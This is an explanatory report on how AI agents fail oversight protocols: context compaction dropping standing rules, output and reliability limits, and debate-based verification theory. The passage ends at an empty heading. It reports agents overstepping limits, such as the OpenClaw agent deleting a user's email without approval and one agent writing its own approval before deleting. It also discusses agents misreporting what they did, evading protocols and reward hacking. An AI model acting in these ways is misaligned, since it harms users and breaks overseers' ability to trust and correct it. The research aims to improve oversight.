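# When oversight protocols ask more than an AI agent can reliably do

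## What oversight protocols require of the agent being overseen

An oversight protocol is a set of required steps that let others trust or correct an AI agent's work. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking many actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. A company that lets an agent change its software might require it to ask before deleting anything, read each file before changing it, run the tests and attach the results.

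Companies want rules like these because nobody watches most of the work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest generally available model, describes engineering runs that last for days and involve hundreds of subagents, which are agents that a lead agent assigns parts of a task. A person who comes back at the end of such a run needs some reason to believe the agent's account of it.

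Oversight protocols usually leave much of the checking to the agent being overseen. That agent could cheat. Less obviously, an agent that isn't trying to cheat may still be unable to do everything the protocol requires. A rule may drop out of the text it is working from, the required evidence may be longer than it can write, or it may miss some of the files. Its final report may then fail to mention what was left out.

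### Tokens, windows and harnesses

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that can be a whole word, part of a long word, or a single character. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can consider at once. Everything in the session counts toward it, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the results of its commands and its own earlier writing. The output limit is a separate, much smaller cap on how much the model can write in a single response.

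A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. For example, when the model outputs a request for a file, the harness fetches it, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The transcript is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

When a long session is about to fill the context window, the harness usually compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a shorter version, so that the agent can continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most harnesses do this when the session reaches 90 to 95% of the window, and that the shorter version is usually a summary the model itself writes. Other methods delete old tool results or the oldest messages.

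After compaction, the transcript can contain messages that the agent no longer sees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, keeps the full message history and shortens only the model's input. A reviewer who later reads the transcript may find a clear instruction at the top and conclude that the agent ignored it, when the instruction had been missing from the agent's input for hours.

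### Checks the agent performs and checks others perform

Five duties commonly fall to the agent: remembering rules, asking permission, reading, testing and reporting.

Remembering matters most for standing rules, the instructions that apply throughout a session. In ProgramBench, for example, one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The opening message forbids the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything that is derived from the original or wraps it. Once the harness has compacted the session, those rules remain in the agent's context only if the summary restates them.

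When a protocol requires an agent to ask a human for permission, the agent has to recognise when to ask. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide for developers, includes a sample prompt that instructs the model to finish all the work it already has authority for, so that the user approves a concrete result at the end. Under the same prompt, the model doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, read-only actions, or anything the user has already authorised or strongly implied. An agent following this prompt has to decide whether each action needs approval, and the human only hears about the actions that the agent decides need it.

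Reading and testing are more mechanical, though they use up much of the budget. Reporting can be demanding. The OpenAI guide suggests a prompt for cases where a skill, meaning a file of instructions for some kind of task, has made the agent pause or change direction. The agent should then link to the file, quote the relevant line, explain how it applies, and separate what the file requires from its own interpretation. This is reasonable for one pause, but over a long session with many such files it adds a lot of writing to the task.

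Other parts of a protocol are outside the agent. A gate is a check, enforced by software, that the agent must pass before it can proceed. A reviewer is a person or another model who reads the work or the transcript. A monitor is a system that watches the agent's activity and raises an alarm. OpenAI runs monitors for GPT-6 Astra that look for signs of misalignment without holding up the agent. Benchmarks use outside checks too. ProgramBench scores the finished program with a suite of tests, and Salle and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the compaction summaries and the transcripts to find which of the rules had been lost.

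The same requirement can often be either an instruction to the agent or a gate that blocks the action, and the two fail in different ways. If "ask me before deleting anything" is an instruction, it works as long as the agent has it in context, recognises when it is about to delete something, and stops. With a gate, the delete command fails until a person approves it, even if the agent has lost the rule entirely. But the gate covers only what its author thought to cover (an agent might empty a file without deleting it), so it doesn't completely replace an agent that understands the point of the rule.

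Many checks that look external also depend on the agent. For example, a reviewer who reads only the agent's closing summary can't tell whether the agent left out a file. To find out, the reviewer has to compare the summary with the transcript or with a list of the files drawn up by someone other than the agent.

### An example: reviewing 200 files

Suppose a protocol requires an agent to review 200 files of 3,000 tokens each, and to write 500 tokens of evidence per file, showing what it looked at and what it concluded. The agent must read 600,000 tokens and write 100,000. By Google's conversion, that is 360,000 to 480,000 words of reading, and 60,000 to 80,000 words of evidence, about the length of a book. (The conversion is for English prose; source code will differ.)

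By their published limits, current models can do this. As of 20 November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a context window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for every model in the company's current line-up. OpenAI released its newest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and an output limit of 128,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same figures for the earlier model. AI Toolbox, a company that sells add-ons for chatbots, reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, and a default output limit of 65,536.

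| Model | Context window | Output limit per response | 600,000 tokens of reading | 100,000 tokens of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 60% of the window | 78% of the limit |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 (922,000 input) | 128,000 | 65% of the input limit | 78% of the limit |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | 57% of the window | 153% of the limit |
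| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 200,000 | 32,000 | 300% of the window | 313% of the limit |

The Gemini output figure is uncertain. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* notes that Google lists both 64,000 and 1 million tokens as the maximum output for another model in the family, without explaining the difference. The words "by default" in AI Toolbox's figures suggest developers may be able to raise the cap.

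Claude Opus 4.1, in the last row, could hold the text of about 66 of the files at once, so no protocol could have had it read all 200 in one context. The current models can hold all 200 with space left over, though there are several reasons to think they have less space left than the percentages suggest.

Reading and writing share the same context window and together take 700,000 tokens. A harness that compacts at 90% of a 1-million-token window will do so at 900,000, which leaves 200,000 for the instructions, the tool calls and whatever reasoning the harness keeps in context. An agent that spends 1,000 tokens thinking about each file will use up all 200,000. If the protocol also requires the agent to reread each file before signing off on it, the total for reading and writing rises to 1.3 million, which exceeds the context window of every model in the table.

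The harness may also impose a much lower limit than the model does. According to UK AISI, when Inspect cannot determine a model's context window, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. At the default threshold of 90%, compaction would then begin at about the 33rd file. Pricing can also give operators a reason to compact early. OpenAI doubles the input price of an entire GPT-6 Astra request if it has more than 272,000 input tokens. To avoid the higher price, an operator would have to compact after about 77 files, with most of the window still empty.

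Whether the output limit matters depends on when the agent writes. The limit applies to a single response, so an agent that writes its 500 tokens right after each file never gets near it. An agent that saves all its evidence for a final report needs 100,000 tokens in a single response. A cap of 128,000 leaves 28,000 to spare, or 140 tokens per file, which must also cover any reasoning that counts as output. With Gemini's default cap, the report would stop at the 131st file. An agent may therefore be able to carry out a protocol that requires evidence after each file, but not one that requires the same evidence in a final report.

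A model may also fail to make good use of everything in its window, though the evidence on this has improved a lot. The software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test, which measures how well a model finds particular items in a long text, at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. It scored 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, the range where the 200-file job would end up. These scores are very good, so a large failure would probably come from something else. But finding a planted item is easier than judging whether a file has a fault in it, so a high score doesn't establish that the agent will review the 190th file as carefully as the tenth.

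An operator could avoid a crowded context window by giving each file to its own subagent. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Each would read 3,000 tokens and write 500, which any current model can do easily. The lead agent would receive 100,000 tokens of evidence about files it had never opened, so its report would be only as good as theirs.

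### The three limits

An agent reaches its context limit when the rules, the files and its own work exceed the text it can take into account at once, so some of that text has to be left out. It reaches its output limit when a protocol requires more evidence than it can fit in the required response. The reliability limit applies when everything fits but the agent still gets some steps wrong. Even a small error rate per step adds up over 200 files.

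Developers publish context and output limits, so anyone can check a protocol against them with arithmetic like that above. They don't publish a comparable figure for reliability, which varies with the task, the wording of the rules and the length of the session, so an operator has to measure it. This matters more as context windows grow. In the 200-file example, an operator could have ruled out Claude Opus 4.1 from its published limits alone. Claude Fable 5.2 can fit the task within its limits, but they don't show how many of the 200 reviews it will do properly.

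### Overloaded humans and evasive agents

Two other problems can produce much the same symptoms as an agent that has run out of capacity.

An oversight protocol can fail because the human overseer has too much to read. Suppose the agent does everything right and delivers evidence on all 200 files. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need four to five hours to read it, and someone with 30 minutes will skim. The protocol then fails even though the agent did its part, and a more capable agent would not help. Requiring longer evidence to catch a careless agent makes this problem worse.

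The other kind of failure is evasion, where an agent could comply but chooses not to. Suppose an agent reports opening 200 files, but the transcript shows that it opened 170. It may be hiding something in the other 30, or it may have lost its place after a compaction. The transcript alone may not show which. An operator could rerun the job in batches of 20. If the agent then opens every file, the size of the original job is the likelier explanation, though an agent that evades only on long jobs would also pass this test.

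The right remedy depends on whether an agent is unable or unwilling to follow the protocol. Smaller batches help an overstretched agent but do little about one that wants to avoid scrutiny. Warnings and penalties may deter an evasive agent, but they can't restore a rule that is no longer in its context. If a ProgramBench agent's summary drops the ban on internet access and the agent then goes online, it has broken the rule without trying to evade it. Both problems can occur in the same setting. Salle and colleagues chose their two ProgramBench tasks partly because agents cheat on them less often than on the others.

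## When a protocol can be carried out at all

An oversight protocol is executable at a given success rate if an agent that tries in good faith completes every required step, reports truthfully on what it did and stays within its budgets at least that often. At a rate of 95%, for example, an agent given a task from the relevant class must have at least a 95% chance of doing all three. Whether a protocol is executable therefore depends on the agent, the class of tasks, the budgets and the required success rate.

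A change in any of the four can change the answer. "The agent" means a model together with its harness, so Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness that compacts at 900,000 tokens is a different agent from the same model in a harness that compacts at 115,000. The class of tasks matters because an agent can have a high average success rate and still fail every job of one kind. If nine jobs in ten involve 20 files and the tenth involves 2,000, an agent that completes every small job and fails every large one has a 90% success rate. An operator who cares about large jobs should treat them as a separate class, where this agent's success rate is zero.

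An agent's budgets, which include context, output, time and money, have to cover the task as well as the protocol. An agent that has to leave half the bugs unfixed to document all its changes is over budget, even if the documentation is perfect.

The operator chooses the required success rate, and confirming that an agent meets it takes many runs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the operator needs 59 runs in a row without a failure, because an agent whose true rate is exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of producing such a streak. Confirming a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

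### Cannot, not dependably, does not try

Suppose the agent in the 200-file example returns evidence for only 150 files. It may be unable to do the rest because the files don't fit within its budgets. It may be able to do the whole job but not reliably, finishing on some runs and losing its place on others. Or it may be able to do the whole job but not try.

Repeated runs help distinguish an agent that can't do the job from one that is unreliable or isn't trying. An agent that can't do the job fails every time until the operator enlarges the budget or shrinks the job. An unreliable agent sometimes succeeds, and tends to miss different files on different runs. An agent that isn't trying does better when its incentives change, for example when the operator tells it that software will count the files it opens. These tests are imperfect, since a warning may also help an unreliable agent by reminding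 it of the rule. An operator also can't observe good faith directly, but a workable substitute is the best success rate the operator can get by changing only the instructions and incentives.

An agent that could read all 200 files but usually reads 150 is a harder case. Suppose it reads all of them in only ten of 100 runs. Those ten runs show that the budgets aren't the obstacle, but the protocol still isn't executable unless a 10% success rate is good enough. The wording of the instructions is part of the protocol, so adding a numbered checklist creates a different protocol. If the checklist raises the number of complete runs to 97, the new protocol may well be executable even though the original isn't.

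The agent may also have decided that 150 files were enough. Agents do leave files unread that would have fit in their context. Stopping for that reason counts as not trying, even if the agent has nothing to hide, because good faith here means attempting the steps the protocol requires, whether or not the agent considers them worthwhile.

Truthful reporting is a separate condition. An agent that reads only 150 of 200 required files has failed to complete the protocol, but if it reports the true number, its operator can assign the other 50 to someone else. If it reports that it read all 200, the operator has no reason to reassign any.

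Finally, suppose the protocol requires the agent to confirm that none of the 200 files has a security fault. Any agent can write that they have none, but completing the step means establishing that this is true. A protocol that accepted the statement alone would be very easy to carry out, but worthless.

### Soundness and completeness

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of true statements. It is sound if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

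A bare confirmation is unsound because a careless agent can write it as easily as a careful one. A protocol that rejected every report would be sound, but no honest agent could pass it. Executability is a kind of completeness that also limits how much work an honest agent has to do.

Classical definitions often put no limit on the prover's computing power. For example, one theorem shows that a fast verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time, but the proof assumes the prover has no such limit. A guarantee that an honest agent could win doesn't help if the agent would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps to make its case.

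Requiring checkable answers can also reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) discusses an earlier finding that models trained to give answers a weaker system can check get fewer answers right than models trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee address this by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate its solution into a checkable form.

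AI debate is the best-developed attempt to apply these ideas to oversight. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The theory treats human judgement as a black box that the judge can query but not inspect. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical theorem about a single prover doesn't carry over to that setting, and that adding a competing prover recovers the lost power.

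The judge in a debate can have very little work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can check the output of a circuit with *s* logic gates by reading only log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The judge can read so little because one debater writes out the value of every gate and the other names a gate it says is wrong. The paper assumes all-powerful debaters and counts only what the judge reads. For an agent with an output limit of 128,000 tokens, writing out a million values is the demanding part.

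### Obfuscated arguments

Early hopes for debate rested on recursion, in which the debaters would split a large argument into parts, then split whichever part they disagreed about, until they reached a claim small enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem.

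Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a primality test to show that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, it could find the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist.

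Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why a failure to find factors proves so little. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been studying, because as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one.

This strategy is fairly general. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process for that subclaim. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions, and it doesn't need to be able to identify which ones are false.

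Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks five steps at random finds the flaw 5% of the time, and has to check 95 steps to find it 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the conclusion could be false only if at least 20 steps were wrong. If it were false, five random checks would find a flaw at least 68% of the time, and 13 would find one at least 95% of the time.

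Obfuscated arguments are a problem for honest debaters as well. If an honest argument is long and every step matters, the opponent can claim that it contains a flaw without pointing to one. Each step the judge checks will be sound, but almost every step of an obfuscated argument is sound too, so a judge strict enough to reject the dishonest argument will also have to reject the honest one.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. This applies well beyond debate. An agent can be right, honest and hard-working, and still be unable to produce the proof that a protocol requires.

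### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, put the honest side's effort into the definition. An honest debater must be able to win within a fixed time limit, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debaters and the judge can do their parts in reasonable time. In its simplest form, the protocol works like this:

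1. The proposer carries out an agreed set of instructions and writes down every step.
2. The critic goes through the steps and, if it finds a wrong one, points to it.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the instructions take T steps, the honest debaters need time on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Every step is written out and the critic can redo each one, so obfuscation isn't a problem.

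People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also has a version of the protocol for uncertain judgements. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would call it flawed. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

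This version requires that if every human judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

A constant number can still be large, though. With K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The constants in the formula come from a proof and nobody has tuned them for use (a computer-checked version of the proof has different ones), so the figure mostly shows how far the theorem is from a procedure that an operator could run. The honest side also wins only 60% of the time, against 40% for a dishonest one. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves this, but reaching 95% takes about 65 independent runs, and the honest side has to redo its work in each.

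The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and that there is an argument a person could check from beginning to end. The honest proposer has to write out that whole argument. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could judge is short.

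In the 200-file example, suppose it takes 10,000 tokens to show a person, step by step, that one file has no security fault. Although the judge would see only a few lines of the full argument, it would be 2 million tokens long, which is 20 times as much evidence as the original protocol required and about twice the context window of Claude Fable 5.2.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, tries to avoid writing everything out. It goes back to splitting questions into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The current version is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

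1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim directly.

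The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly identifies the direction of that error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify which estimate is badly wrong, so it gains very little from the obfuscation.

The honest prover no longer has to write out the whole argument, but it must know the right answer to any subclaim that might come up and find a stable way to split the question. The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer may change with probability at most ρε. If a claim rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all 100 of its subclaims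 to be true, ρ is 100.

An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of rounds. If a prover is right only a fraction p of the time, some estimator can hold its average payoff to about p times that amount. Training therefore rewards correct answers, but the guarantee applies only on average, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability. If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct.

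The estimator's size grows with q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only with very few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

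The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors. Beth Barnes had replied to the original announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She admired the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Her view seems fair, because a correct argument still loses if it is unstable.

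### Why "every" is hard to prove

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol for the same class of problems that gives a stronger guarantee. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors among them. If it is too sensitive, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate moves to that subclaim and continues until a person judges the last one.

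The critic never has to work out which subclaim is false, because if the proposer's answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of selecting a false one. When the proposer says two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, that chance is one in four, and 11 independent attempts would expose a one-round lie about 96% of the time. If the proposer says 50 of 99 papers support it, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

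Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements. For example, the claim "none of these 200 files has a security fault" is true only if all 200 of its parts are true, so ρ is 200. A checker that is right 95% of the time then needs at least 180 judgements, so spot checks can't replace reading nearly all the files.

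Claims of this kind are common in oversight protocols, which often require an agent to check every file or never break a rule. Some are easy to verify without asking a person. For example, software can count the files an agent opened. The bound applies where each part of a claim needs human judgement and the checker has no other information about that part.

Robustness also matters when there is no second debater. Chen and colleagues construct proofs with a single prover for cases where the answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. A verifier can then rely on spot checks. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This could help with unreliable judgements, but it adds work, and a single unsafe file would still make "every file is safe" false, even if five people were asked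 about each file.

### Experiments with debate

Training has not so far confirmed the theory of prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the protocol to train models on multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning over long texts. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibria in the theorems and the ones that gradient-based training can find. This is one study, but it tests whether training can reach the equilibria in the theorems, which the existence proof leaves open.

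Other forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from training strong models with a weaker AI judge that stays fixed. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring, and RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI.

Debate still needs a capable enough judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debates about code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

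*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help them. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so the experiment tested how well judges use short arguments and put very little strain on the honest debater.

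## How context limits remove rules the agent was following

In February 2026 an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and other accounts. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot that Willison describes shows her sending three messages in three minutes to make it stop, while it kept deleting. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

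Yue blamed compaction. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction had only ever been in the chat. The agent wrote it into a memory file on disk afterwards.

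Yue's explanation is plausible, but it rests on her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed something. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after her new messages. Researchers have since reproduced the first part of the failure, in which an agent waits for approval until its context is compacted and then stops waiting.

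### What happens during compaction

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a loop that OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and most other popular agents share:

1. The harness starts the context with a system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and then adds to it as the session goes on.
2. Before every call to the model, it checks the length of the context, and compacts the session if the context is too long.
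3. When the context fills up again, the harness summarises the first summary together with everything that has happened since.

Every summary therefore has to include an instruction from the start of the session. Once one summary omits it, the next one can't include it unless the user or a file has repeated it.

Most harnesses keep the full history on disk, so in principle they could write each new summary from it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5, summarising a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Summarising the previous summary is much cheaper.

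The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player sees the whole session and sends a single message to another player, who must answer a question the first player couldn't foresee. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that does the same in the game.

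Some kinds of information take considerable space to preserve. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space.

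Standing rules usually take up little space in a summary. "Ask me before deleting anything" is fewer than ten tokens, while even a short summary runs to several hundred. If the summary omits the rule, lack of space is rarely the only reason.

### Why the rules go first

A compaction summary exists to let the agent continue its task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a default prompt from Anthropic that asks for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state, the next steps and what the agent has learned. The prompt doesn't mention rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing such a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, whereas the agent needs the rules only to continue correctly. For example, an agent can clear an inbox without remembering that it was supposed to wait.

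Real coding sessions fit this explanation. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions between people and coding agents and had a model list the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the constraints that specified a feature to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but that code won't show that the user said not to touch the database.

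Asking for the rules in the summary prompt helps, but summaries still drop many of them. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. Salle and colleagues' prompt for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch, also asked for constraints that should persist, but the summaries dropped many of them. Wang and colleagues changed Anthropic's prompt to ask that every lasting constraint be preserved. In long chats, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

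Longer sessions also lose more rules, because summaries hardly grow with the material they cover. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one model wrote 533 tokens to summarise a session of 10,000 tokens, and 631 to summarise one of 100,000. In sessions with heavy tool use, the best methods preserved about 90% of rules at the shorter length and far fewer at the longer one. Survival also depended on where in the session the user stated a rule. For the same model, at 100,000 tokens, 36% of rules survived from the first message, 57% from the middle, and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users tend to state standing rules at the beginning, which was usually the worst place in these tests.

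Wang and colleagues report that only 17% of rules survived compaction on average across eight methods and three kinds of session. Results ranged from 0% to 98%. The rules came at the start of the session, and the two methods that don't write a summary each preserved at most 0.4% of them. One of these keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens. Without those two, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt preserved 98% of the rules in research sessions and 88% in sessions with heavy tool use, but 7% in long chats. The 17% average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular agent will do, though no method was reliable in all three kinds of session.

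### From a lost rule to a broken one

Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's situation. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

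The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted at least one email in 30 of them. The number of sessions with deletions fell to 13 when the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule.

The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the rule, and in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the rule survived. The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they continue from only 20 summaries, each with five wordings of "keep going", but the difference before and after compaction is still large.

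The 13 failures after a reminder show that an agent can still break a rule that has been restored to its context, which is a separate problem from losing the rule. In one session the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation while issuing the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, a company rule might forbid email to outside addresses, and the user would later ask the agent to email someone outside the company. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. Models that had never received the rule did what it forbade in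 47% of runs, so compaction removed most of the rule's effect.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. These figures are rough because each model had only 27 runs.

Whether the rule was still in the summary made most of the difference. Chen had three other models read the summaries from 81 runs and took the majority verdict. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it had survived, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. (A larger sample, which includes runs from a separate set of attack experiments, gave 0% and 38%.)

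This comparison could mislead if the runs that lost the rule were harder in some other way, so Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, but never when Chen put it back into the same summary or when the model had the uncompacted history. This is good evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the work. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs after reading a summary by DeepSeek, but in only 7% after reading its own. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for compaction may therefore get more violations from an agent that hasn't changed.

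The way the rule reached the agent was just as important. Chen delivered the same rules through four channels and measured how much compaction raised the violation rate:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

The harness preserved the system message and compacted the rest. The result for memory entries seems to contradict the advice to keep rules in a memory file. The file survives compaction, but the agent sees its contents afterwards only if the harness reloads them or the agent reopens the file.

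Compaction also affected some rules much more than others. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a required language for email, but by six for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. An operator who tests an agent only on obvious dangers could easily miss the problem.

### Long coding runs

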